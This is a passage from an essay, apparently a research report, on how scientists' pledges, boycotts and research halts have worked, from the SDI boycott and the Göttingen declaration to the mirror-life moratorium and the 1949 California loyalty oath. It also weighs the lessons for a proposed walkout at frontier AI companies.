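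Even if every university had refused to take part, most of the SDI programme would have been unaffected. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an aide to the head of SDI, told Physics Today that very little of the programme's research was basic. The pledge had been written for professors, but the major contractors included the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore and companies such as Lockheed and General Electric.

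British scientists began circulating their own version of the pledge in May 1986. By November, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments it had reached had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. By then, British organisations had received £25.7 million in SDI contracts, nearly a third of which went to government laboratories. In December, the American defence secretary visited London and assigned another $10 million of work to the British defence ministry.

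The Pentagon had already learned during the Vietnam War that it could replace whole universities too. Student protests were making military research awkward at places like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Harvard. A Pentagon programme called Project THEMIS spent $88 million over three years on universities in 42 states, choosing departments that had done little defence work. One scholar whom Bridger cites thinks campus protest was an important reason for spreading the money around, though the government had others. Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, sought the contracts that neighbouring universities no longer wanted. In 1970 he told defence contractors that they could "avoid many of the extremist attitudes" by hiring his students. Northeastern's research grew dramatically over the next decade, but by late 1985 at least half of its physics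 faculty had signed the pledge against SDI.

### What a random sample thought

A list of signatures doesn't show what non-signers believe, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's membership directory. Physics Today reported the results, and the table shows the answers most relevant to the boycott.

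| Question | Against SDI | For SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction? | 54% | 29% |
| Should the US deploy SDI systems? | 62% | 23% |
| Should it test them? | 49% | 43% |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on SDI? | 21% | 77% |

The organisers were right that most physicists disliked the programme. Those polled also expected, by 83 to 11 per cent, that the Soviet Union would find effective countermeasures to any system that worked against its existing weapons. But the grants that professors were refusing paid for basic research, the part of SDI that physicists overwhelmingly supported. A physicist could think a missile shield was a bad idea and still see nothing wrong with studying lasers at the Pentagon's expense, which largely explains the 3,000 proposals.

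The poll also shows how misleading a self-selected count can be. That spring William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States, saying in his opening sentence that he considered SDI "doomed to failure". About a third replied, and they opposed the programme by 461 to 20, or 23 to one. In the poll's random sample, the ratio was not quite two to one. Academy members may well have been more hostile to SDI than other physicists, but some of the gap surely comes from who chose to reply.

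### Why laboratory staff wrote a letter instead

Refusals would have hurt SDI most at industrial and government laboratories, but hardly anybody asked the staff there to refuse. A professor who signed the pledge could apply to another agency for funding and continue working. Laboratory staff usually had little say over where their funding came from, so for some of them, pledging to reject SDI funds would have meant promising to resign.

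Opponents at the laboratories wrote to Congress instead. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) began circulating a letter in March 1986 that asked Congress to hold SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research" while it weighed the costs and risks. The sponsors included J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years and had been in charge of designing new weapons. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told Physics Today that the sponsors wanted to counter officials' suggestions that SDI's opponents were outside the scientific mainstream.

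The letter was more moderate than the pledge and closer to what physicists in the random sample wanted, since its signers accepted research and objected to the size of the programme. They gave up nothing by signing, though they might have faced trouble at work. This seems to me a common problem with pledges, and a hard one to design around, because the people who can sign without giving much up are often people the project can do without.

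Pressure from outside didn't make weapons scientists more willing to leave either. In the 1980s protesters held daily vigils at the gates of Livermore. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whose work Bridger summarises, interviewed staff there and found that many had opposed the Vietnam War and sympathised with environmentalists. But they believed their weapons prevented wars, and Gusterson concluded that the protests strengthened that belief for many of them.

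### Was it fair to press colleagues?

*Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* gives the main reason that John Kogut, an Illinois physicist, helped run the campaign. He believed SDI would make nuclear war more likely, because space weapons would both threaten and invite a first strike without providing real protection. The Christian Science Monitor's *Against research?* described a scientist's refusal to build "a killer weapon" as understandable, but objected to a boycott of research on a non-nuclear shield. Kogut's argument answers that objection. If he was right about first strikes, the difference between a shield and a weapon matters much less, because the shield would also make nuclear war more likely.

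Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but he opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academics depend on their peers to judge their work, and that these judgements should be about its merit. He thought that even informal pressure among colleagues over which causes are just and whose money is acceptable damages the intellectual climate.

Ruina had a point, especially about departments where many of the faculty signed. If three-quarters have signed, a young physicist who wants an SDI grant knows how the people deciding on her tenure feel about it. The pledge also explicitly encouraged signers to recruit others. But as Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Ruina's argument leaves out the pressure that came with the money. Political decisions determine research funding, and Siekevitz thought that scientists should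 be free to resist that pressure and to tell other scientists that they were doing so.

At his confirmation hearing, Donald Hicks, the under secretary of defense, said he had no particular interest in giving the department's money to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Many signers ordinarily accepted other military funding, so the remark gave them reason to worry about losing more than the SDI grants they were giving up. It is unclear whether any of them lost a grant over it. Still, an official who controls research budgets can harm a dissenting scientist more than a disapproving colleague usually can, and Hicks was proposing to judge researchers by their politics, which is what Ruina objected to.

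### Congress slowed the programme

SDI's budget shows where the delay came from. Physics Today's *SDI*, published in January 1987, compares what the administration asked for with what Congress granted, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2,001 | 1,621 | 19% |
| 1986 | 4,010 | 3,109 | 22% |
| 1987 | 5,406 | 3,530 | 35% |

The cuts led managers to shelve space-based lasers and limit several other lines of research. General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, had warned a House committee that losing even $1 billion in 1987 would delay the final decision on the system, and Congress then cut nearly $1.9 billion. Spending still more than doubled in two years, so the programme was growing, but more slowly than planned.

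Congress made the first cut for a fiscal year that began in October 1984, seven months before anyone at Cornell started collecting signatures, so the boycott can't have caused it. The cuts got deeper during the campaign, and Kogut wrote that it had convinced many members of Congress. But the administration's requests were rising so steeply that Congress could cut a larger share each year and still provide generous funding.

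Members of Congress had many other reasons to doubt SDI. In May 1986, the same month the organisers announced their totals, 49 senators signed a letter complaining that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology. Computer experts had reported that nobody could write software reliable enough to work the first time in a real battle. Congress's own technology office was sceptical, and money was tight. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the programme was collapsing for technological, strategic, fiscal and above all political reasons. Scientists contributed to several of these doubts, mostly by analysing the system and testifying about it.

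An earlier fight over missile defence suggests that analysis and testimony can be enough without a mass pledge to refuse the work. Around 1970 physicists including Hans Bethe testified against the Nixon administration's Safeguard system, as did all four former presidential science advisers. Bridger credits their unity and mainly technical arguments with turning Congress against it and preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The SDI pledge may have added something, since a majority of the top departments is harder to dismiss than a few experts, but nobody has separated its effect from other influences.

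The pledge's effect on universities is easier to trace. Physics Today reported that after the campaign spread to Cornell's faculty and administration, the university required anyone applying for SDI money to state in writing that Cornell did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The presidents of MIT and the California Institute of Technology also complained publicly that officials were presenting individual researchers' contracts as their institutions' approval. The pledge had objected to this use of universities' prestige. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott as a social movement, treats it as a challenge to how the military and universities did research together.

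Later judgements of the boycott's effect on recruitment are less favorable. Bridger thinks the number of scientists who openly opposed SDI was unprecedented and significant, but she writes that thousands of others "stood up to receive those same contracts". Gronlund herself had conceded in 1986 that lots of people were still willing to work on SDI.

### Eighteen West German professors

The best-known refusal by physicists outside the United States came in April 1957. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted nuclear weapons for his army and had described tactical ones as little more than a development of artillery. Nuclear scientists had already tried and failed to talk his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, out of the plan, according to the University of Göttingen. A week after Adenauer's remark, 18 professors published a declaration calling on West Germany to give up nuclear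 weapons. They included Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg.

In the *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) said that none of them would take part "in any way" in producing, testing or using atomic weapons, though they promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy. West Germany never had its own bomb, and speakers at anniversaries often give the professors much of the credit.

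The political scientist Robert Lorenz calls this claim a clear exaggeration in *Protest der Physiker* (2011). He doubts that the declaration influenced what the government did for more than a few months, if at all, and thinks the allies decided the matter. Hardly any of them wanted West Germany to control nuclear weapons, and it could not acquire them against Washington's will. The United States offered a compromise in which German forces received launchers that could fire American warheads with both governments' consent. By 1963 several branches of the army had such launchers, which was fairly close to what Adenauer and Strauss had wanted. West Germany formally gave up nuclear weapons only through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than a decade after the declaration.

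The compromise also shows how little the refusal withheld, since West Germany could borrow finished warheads from an ally and did not need Heisenberg to design one. The allies kept West Germany from building its own bomb, so the boycott was never tested. If the country had tried, losing so many of its best nuclear scientists might have mattered a great deal, because it had far fewer people to replace them than there were American physicists who could do SDI research.

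The declaration did much better as a public warning. Adenauer was furious, and worried about that September's election. The opposition Social Democrats wrote the professors' demands into their programme, and the liberal Free Democrats came out against arming the German forces with nuclear weapons. Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel laureate, broadcast his own warning within two weeks. But Adenauer changed the subject to the Soviet threat and won 50.2 per cent of the vote, one of the most decisive victories in German electoral history.

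Two years earlier, some of the same scientists had signed a similar appeal, the Mainau declaration, which soon faded from public attention. Lorenz attributes the Göttingen text's success to the coming election, the signers' fame and a conflict that newspapers could present as professors against the chancellor. The signers' personal refusal probably also helped make it a good story. All of them became more prominent, and for Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the main author, it began a much larger public career. Lorenz therefore sees moral responsibility as one motive among several, alongside the professors' plans for German science.

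### Bethe's appeal and the weapons laboratories

Bethe's call on scientists to stop weapons work appeared in July 1995, some months before Joseph Rotblat read it out in his Nobel speech. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, released it in Hiroshima. Bethe, then 88, wrote that whether or not governments agreed to stop developing nuclear weapons, individual scientists could influence the process "by withholding their skills".

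Leading veterans of the project, including Glenn Seaborg and Herbert York, endorsed the appeal. The federation had never before asked scientists to stop such work in its 50 years, according to its *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995). Some observers remarked that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of each other, because asking colleagues to stop implies that those who continue are doing wrong. Rotblat's Pugwash movement had considered such an appeal but never issued one.

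Bethe asked scientists to refuse weapons work, but he didn't organise a pledge that designers at Livermore could sign, so there is no count of how many followed his appeal. It had famous endorsers, most of whom had left weapons design long before. In 1997 Bethe asked President Clinton to rule out research on new nuclear weapons, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997) reported.

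By then, the end of the Cold War had already changed the laboratories' main task to keeping existing warheads safe and reliable without underground tests. On a natural reading, Bethe's appeal did not cover much of that work, since he objected to "further" nuclear weapons. A physicist who checked ageing warheads could have agreed with his letter and continued her work, although his demand that scientists stop "improving" weapons might have made her hesitate.

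The laboratories did have trouble recruiting in the years that followed, and Congress set up a panel to study the problem. That panel, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), visited the sites and asked students, faculty and university placement officers what they thought of working there. It described an ageing workforce unsure of its future, strong competition for technical talent, and worrying trends in the supply of new graduates. It also criticised the government's management of the programme. None of the 12 headings in its findings concerns scientists who refused on moral grounds. One of its members, the physicist Sidney Drell, had testified against SDI, but opposing one weapons programme did not stop him from helping to staff another.

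The recruiting difficulties were manageable. In 2003 the weapons complex had about 10,200 workers with critical skills, 37 per cent of them over 51. The GAO, Congress's auditor, judged the contractors' recruitment and retention "generally effective" in *National Nuclear Security Administration*. It named slow security clearances and a shrinking pool of people with technical training as obstacles. More recently, Werber, Klotz and colleagues described much the same problems in *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, notably demographics and competition for skills.

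Bethe's influence would be hard to find in these figures even if he had some. A graduate who thinks weapons work is shameful never applies, and recruiters may record only that the pool is shrinking. The dot-com boom of the late 1990s would have drawn many of the same people away anyway. The commission's first recommendation was to "fortify the sense of mission", which suggests that recruits care about what the work is for. But the commission thought staff doubted whether their government still wanted the work done, and it asked Congress and the administration to reassure them.

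## Have biologists' voluntary halts held?

Biologists have halted research that some of them thought too dangerous three times since 1974. The halts on gene splicing and on risky virus experiments lasted a few years at most before the work resumed. The newest halt covers mirror life, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary living things. No one appears to have broken it, but making such an organism isn't yet possible.

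All three halts were closer to moratoriums than to personal pledges like the physicists' boycott of Star Wars funding, so researchers who stopped could usually expect to resume most of their work.

| | Gene splicing | Risky virus experiments | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the halt | Leading molecular biologists, in 1974 | Flu researchers, in 2012; the US government, in 2014 | 38 scientists, in December 2024 |
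| Who had to stop | Any laboratory planning certain experiments | Researchers making H5N1 flu more transmissible; later, anyone using US funds for such work on several viruses | Anyone trying to build a mirror organism |
| Who could do the work | A growing number of laboratories | A fairly small number of secure laboratories | Nobody yet |
| What stopping cost | A delay | A delay, or a search for other money | A distant ambition |
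| Who paid for the research | Mostly governments | Mostly governments | Mostly governments |
| How long it lasted | About two years | Three years for the US funding pause | Two years so far |
| What ended it | Federal safety rules | A US government decision | Still in place, informally |

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, puts genetic material from one organism into another. Some scientists feared that an engineered virus or bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. After the 1974 request for a halt, geneticists met in 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how to proceed safely. Their closing statement became the blueprint for federal guidelines, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The National Institutes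 of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued the guidelines in June 1976. Ornes (2026) explains in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that they sorted experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory containment.

This halt was fairly easy to observe because biologists mainly had to put off some experiments for about two years, and could then do most of them with suitable precautions. From 1976, a laboratory that ignored the guidelines risked losing its NIH grants, so compliance no longer depended on goodwill alone.

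Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of scientific restraint. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants began to draw up guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, complained that his colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

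Some local rules were stricter than the scientists' own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed ordinances on gene splicing in its university laboratories, and the state's highest court upheld them against a challenge from industry. The biotechnology company Biogen still chose Cambridge for its pilot plant. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), an account of a workshop, attributes that choice to the stability the rules provided. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it suggests that restrictions don't always drive an industry away.

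The epidemic that biologists feared in 1974 never came. According to the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025), computational biologist Alexander Titus sees gene splicing as one of several technologies that brought benefits without the disasters people feared. He may be right that the danger was small, but laboratories also took precautions, and the absence of an accident doesn't show whether those were needed.

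### Bird flu and the funding pause

In January 2012, researchers who had been making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible voluntarily paused that work. Their pause was a harder test than the one on mirror life has been so far, because they already knew how to do what they were giving up. It did not settle whether such experiments should be done, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding them, for coronaviruses as well as influenza. The NIH lifted the funding ban three years later.

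Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, doubts that everybody stopped. She told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the NIH lifted its ban, and that work seemed to have continued in the background. The timing suggests this, but some researchers may have been holding results from before the ban. Others may have found money elsewhere, which an American funding ban could not prevent.

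### Why biologists fear mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. With suitable food and no contact with other life, it would work just like its ordinary counterpart.

In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that because immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, they might respond to mirror bacteria weakly or not at all. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them out. Mirror bacteria could enter the same way and then multiply unchecked, in plants and animals as well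 as people.

Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat than their rivals because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. But common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists behind the warning, told Zadeh that even slow growth would be exponential if few of the bacteria died.

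Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance not found in nature, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues think that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone could fairly easily remove it on purpose. They also doubt that anyone could distribute mirror antibiotics widely enough to protect whole ecosystems. In their worst case, which they say they cannot rule out, the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

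### How the pioneers changed their minds

Five years before the warning, many of the people who issued it had wanted to build mirror bacteria. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, told Ornes. That year the foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota. Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union paid for related work.

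Chemists published a short warning about mirror organisms in 1992, but few people took it seriously while the technology seemed remote. Glass recalled that the Virginia meeting included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not part of the project, raised the alarm. He had been studying the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked immunologists and ecologists, who could not reassure him either. By early 2024 a larger group, including Adamala, was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass joined the discussions and said he "started feeling ill" as he realised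 where his last 20 years of work might lead.

This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to escape the unilateralist's curse. The biologists shared what they knew before anyone could go ahead, and they persuaded some of the most optimistic people in the field. Adamala had public money to work towards a mirror cell but decided against it. She told Zadeh that no one had ordered her to stop and that the change was "very gradual".

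Adamala did not have to give up her career, but she gave up a goal that she and Glass had looked forward to reaching in the coming decades, as they wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. She and her colleagues want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue, along with research on individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs. They argue that patients would lose little, because chemists can make those molecules without mirror bacteria.

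### From a warning to an informal moratorium

The 38 scientists who signed the warning included two Nobel laureates and several researchers at Chinese institutions. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders announce they would not fund any. Both recommendations would lapse if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

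Two months later, biologists marked the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar with another meeting nearby. Participants drafted "entreaties" rather than a joint statement, which the organisers did not seek. Each entreaty needed at least 30 named authors or endorsers to appear, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Twenty-seven met that threshold. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed the one on mirror life. Under it, nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

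The entreaty calls for ways to govern the research, but signers make no personal promise, so it isn't quite a pledge not to build. That may matter less than usual, because some of the endorsers' colleagues had dropped the work before anyone asked them to sign.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee later recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. In its brief, *Mirror Life*, the board warned that further progress could make such an organism cheaper and simpler to build, so more people might try.

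None of these bodies can stop a laboratory's work, but funders can stop projects that depend on their money. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not support work aimed at mirror organisms. Renaissance Philanthropy announced its refusal in November 2025. Britain's national research funder has only listed mirror biology among the topics with a potential for misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium. He called a halt on research aimed directly at mirror life "a simple ask".

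So far nobody seems to be defying the warning. Its co-authors believe that no one is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* likewise reported no known active group in July 2026. But *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts the capability 10 to 30 years away, so mirror bacteria would not exist today even without a halt. The projects that Ireland describes as "scaled back or abandoned" are better evidence, because they show researchers and funders changing their plans. These cases are few, though, since only a few scientists ever had mirror cells as a long-term goal, according to Think Global Health.

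### The scientists who disagree

Some of the critics think mirror bacteria would be feeble. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, as saying they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He expects natural organisms to outcompete them for food. Oehm expects the lack of predators to make up for the shortage of food. It is very hard to find out which effect would be larger without releasing the organism.

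Immunity is easier to investigate, because researchers can test many more mirror molecules without making anything alive. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror versions of protein fragments provoked strong immune responses. Others note that some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both forms, and that the immune system can recognise either. Adamala and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Fady's centre is offering grants for more of these tests.

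Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. The World Health Organization agrees that a few existing antibiotics might work. But new drugs would mostly help people who could get them, and they would not protect forests or fisheries. If mirror bacteria spread as Adamala and colleagues fear, antibiotics would make the outcome less terrible for humans, but it would still be unacceptable.

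Other critics accept that there may be some risk but think it gets too much attention. Ellington told Ornes he would put it at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Titus calls it a doomsday scenario that distracts from measurable biological threats. Zadeh suggests that part of the disagreement is philosophical. Coefficient Giving, which helps fund the group that raised the alarm, has ties to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters greatly. Someone who holds this view may worry about even a tiny chance of extinction. However, the harm that Adamala and colleagues describe would also fall on people alive today, so one can reject longtermism and still oppose making mirror bacteria.

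Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to bans. He argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that halting mirror research now would be like banning alternating current before electrification, or molecular cloning before it produced insulin. The comparison works well against a ban on all mirror molecules, which the 38 scientists also oppose. It is less convincing for mirror bacteria because, unlike electricity, they could escape and reproduce. Zhu also thinks it "crucial to distinguish" the molecules from the organism, so he and the 38 scientists disagree mainly about the work in between.

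### Which precursor work should stop?

Adamala and colleagues want nobody to go as far towards a mirror cell as producing a complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins that would be enough to build the cell. They want no new restrictions on chemists who make individual mirror molecules for other purposes. There is no clear guidance in their article on a lot of the research between these limits. John Evans, an ethicist at the University of California, San Diego, and four colleagues pointed out this gap in slides published by the National Academies.

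The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and is itself made of more than 50 proteins and long strands of RNA. Zhu has spent a decade working towards a mirror version. In 2022 he and Yuan Xu made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genes into RNA, as Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. A mirror ribosome could use that RNA to make mirror proteins, but Zhu wrote in 2025 that his laboratory was still years away from making one.

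Zhu wants a mirror ribosome because it could produce drug candidates faster than chemists can. Adamala would stop short of making one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass says the estimate that a mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away would no longer hold if Zhu succeeded. Fady would prefer that no one made a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one for use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living organism.

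Fady's compromise would keep the medical benefits but rely on every later user to observe the same limit. Oehm told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw a line "just before the final bad outcome", because even a slight breach would put the world at risk. His advice is sensible, but he has less to lose from it than Zhu, who would have to abandon his laboratory's main project. Oehm's company works on mirror proteins, and a line that allowed the useful molecules would probably not affect it.

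Biologists may have agreed so quickly about mirror cells, but not about the ribosome, because hardly anyone had to give up current work to oppose mirror cells. Red lines were on the agenda for a conference in Singapore planned for September 2026, but better mutual understanding alone is unlikely to end the disagreement, since Zhu and Adamala understand the science equally well.

Evans and colleagues propose a middle course, in which researchers would pause at agreed points and decide whether to go further. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to them in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that this would help legitimate researchers deliberate but would not stop somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Controls on supplies look more useful for stopping such a person. Under one proposal, companies that synthesise DNA could sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but nothing resembling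 a whole genome. This would make the work harder even for people who had never endorsed the appeal.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The May 2026 proposal for a walkout at AI companies cites mirror life as its model. Five circumstances plausibly helped the halts in biology, although three cases cannot prove what makes a halt succeed. Frontier AI shares only some of those circumstances.

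A halt is easier to keep when few groups can do the work. Building a mirror bacterium would require large investments and several scientific breakthroughs, so a handful of funders could stop most teams from trying by refusing to fund them. A consensus offers far less protection when one determined scientist can do the work alone, as He Jiankui showed in 2018 by producing gene-edited babies. Frontier AI is fairly well suited to a halt in this respect. The walkout proposal names only seven companies, although others may not be far behind.

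Commercial pressure would make a voluntary halt much harder to sustain in AI than in mirror-bacteria research. Nobody sells mirror bacteria or is about to, and companies can make the mirror molecules they want without them. "Mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous," Oehm told BBC Science Focus, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. AI companies already sell their most capable models, and the same model can help a customer and worry a safety researcher. The dispute over the Statement on Superintelligence showed that AI has no equally clear line between useful and dangerous work.

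Stopping was also easier for the biologists because they did it at least a decade before anyone could succeed, when there were no factories to close and few careers to ruin. But the frontier AI laboratories are already training the systems that worry people. The bird flu researchers showed that scientists can pause work they already know how to do, but their pause didn't require an entire industry to do without its next product.

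Adamala and Glass were among the researchers who had been trying to build mirror cells and then led the effort to stop that work, so critics could not easily dismiss them as outsiders who misunderstood the research. Warnings about AI have some of the same credibility, because Hinton and Bengio have both given them and did as much as anyone to create the field. But neither runs a frontier laboratory, and the people who do have continued to develop the technology. A closer parallel to Adamala would be the head of a leading laboratory who closed its largest project and persuaded rivals to do the same.

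The biggest difference between biology and AI may be who funds the work. Lentzos told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth", and she would look to funders and academic publishers for it, because scientists depend on both. The NIH had this power over gene splicing. AI companies don't need journals to publish their work, and their money comes from investors and customers, who mostly want the work to continue. Governments could intervene by law, but in early 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to loosen its limits.

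Mirror life is therefore a weaker precedent for the walkout than its organisers might hope. It is a better precedent for AI researchers who want to rule out a line of work before any company has built a business on it.

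## What do compulsory oaths and research restrictions do to talent?

Biologists themselves called most of the halts to research in their field. When an employer or government imposes an oath or restriction instead, scientists who object can resign, find other funding or work with colleagues abroad.

The best-documented compulsory oath for scientists is the one the University of California introduced in 1949 and dropped in 1951. It tested political membership and did not forbid any research, so scientists who refused to sign were not refusing to build anything. The episode is good evidence of what compulsion does to a scientific staff, but weak evidence of whether refusing to build a technology slows its development.

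### The California loyalty oath

In March 1949 Robert Sproul, president of the University of California, asked its governing board, the regents, to make all staff swear that they supported no organisation seeking to overthrow the government. State legislators were hunting for communists, and Sproul apparently hoped to keep them from taking control of loyalty matters there. The regents agreed unanimously after little discussion, according to Robert Greenberg's account in the Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California*. Professors did not see the text until June.

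The medieval historian Ernst Kantorowicz had lost a post in Germany after refusing to swear a Nazi oath. When University of California faculty met to protest the university's loyalty oath, he warned them that oaths tend to grow. "A new word will be added," he said, in a speech quoted by the UC Irvine School of Humanities. Ten days later the regents rewrote the oath to name the Communist Party.

Few of the objectors were defending communism. The university had barred communists from its staff since 1940, and 79 per cent of the professors who voted in a secret ballot in March 1950 supported that policy. But many of them objected to proving their innocence under threat of dismissal. They also feared for tenure, the right to a permanent post, because the regents had tied the oath to annual contracts. After eight months, 13.5 per cent of the faculty had still not signed, according to TIME's *Sign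 Here*, and the regents issued an ultimatum.

An alumni committee brokered a compromise in April 1950. The statement denying party membership moved into the employment contract, and anyone who would not sign could explain why to a faculty committee, but the regents kept the final decision.

On 23 June the regents voted to dismiss 157 employees. They kept on another 62 faculty members who had not signed, according to *Panofsky agonistes* (Jackson, 2009), a history of the affair by a Berkeley physicist. In July they voted by 10 to 9 to retain the professors the committees had cleared, but in August they reversed themselves by 12 to 10. About half of the 62 eventually signed, and the university dismissed 31 faculty members.

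By then the regents were no longer arguing that the professors might be communists. Arthur McFadden, who favoured the dismissals, admitted that no regent had ever accused a faculty member of being one. A regent who opposed the dismissals complained that the issue had become "demanding obedience to the law of the Regents". The regents also dismissed Irving Fox, a teaching assistant at Berkeley, after a hearing, even though he had signed the oath, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Fight on California Oath Continues*.

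### How many people did the university lose?

Greenberg writes that few if any of the 157 employees belonged to the Academic Senate, the body of regular faculty, and that most were staff members leaving in disgust. A Senate committee counted 26 dismissed faculty in February 1951, according to *The loyalty oath* (McKay, 1998), while Jackson and most later accounts say 31.

The same committee counted 37 people who had resigned in protest, more than the university had dismissed by either count of dismissals. The university also had to drop 55 courses.

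Another 47 people turned down job offers, including the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the physicist Edward Teller, a strong anti-communist who was pressing for the hydrogen bomb. An oath can therefore repel even people who could truthfully swear it. Those offered jobs could refuse more easily than existing staff because they already had good posts elsewhere.

Even these figures probably miss some departures. David Saxon, a physicist who lost his post at the Los Angeles campus for refusing to sign, told McKay that some colleagues had signed and then moved to other universities without giving their reasons. Those colleagues would not appear on any list of refusers. But professors change jobs every year, and some who left in 1950 and 1951 would have gone without any oath.

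### Six departures from Berkeley physics

Jackson counts six people who left the Berkeley physics department because of the oath, including all four of its theorists. Howard Wilcox and Geoffrey Chew resigned on principle in the summer of 1950. The university dismissed Gian-Carlo Wick and Harold Lewis for not signing. Wolfgang Panofsky and Robert Serber resigned by the following summer.

It is doubtful that Serber left because of the oath. Crease (2009), in *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty*, a letter responding to Jackson's article, pointed out that Serber had signed it. Citing Serber's memoir, Crease wrote that the deciding factor was a rift between Ernest Lawrence, who ran Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos.

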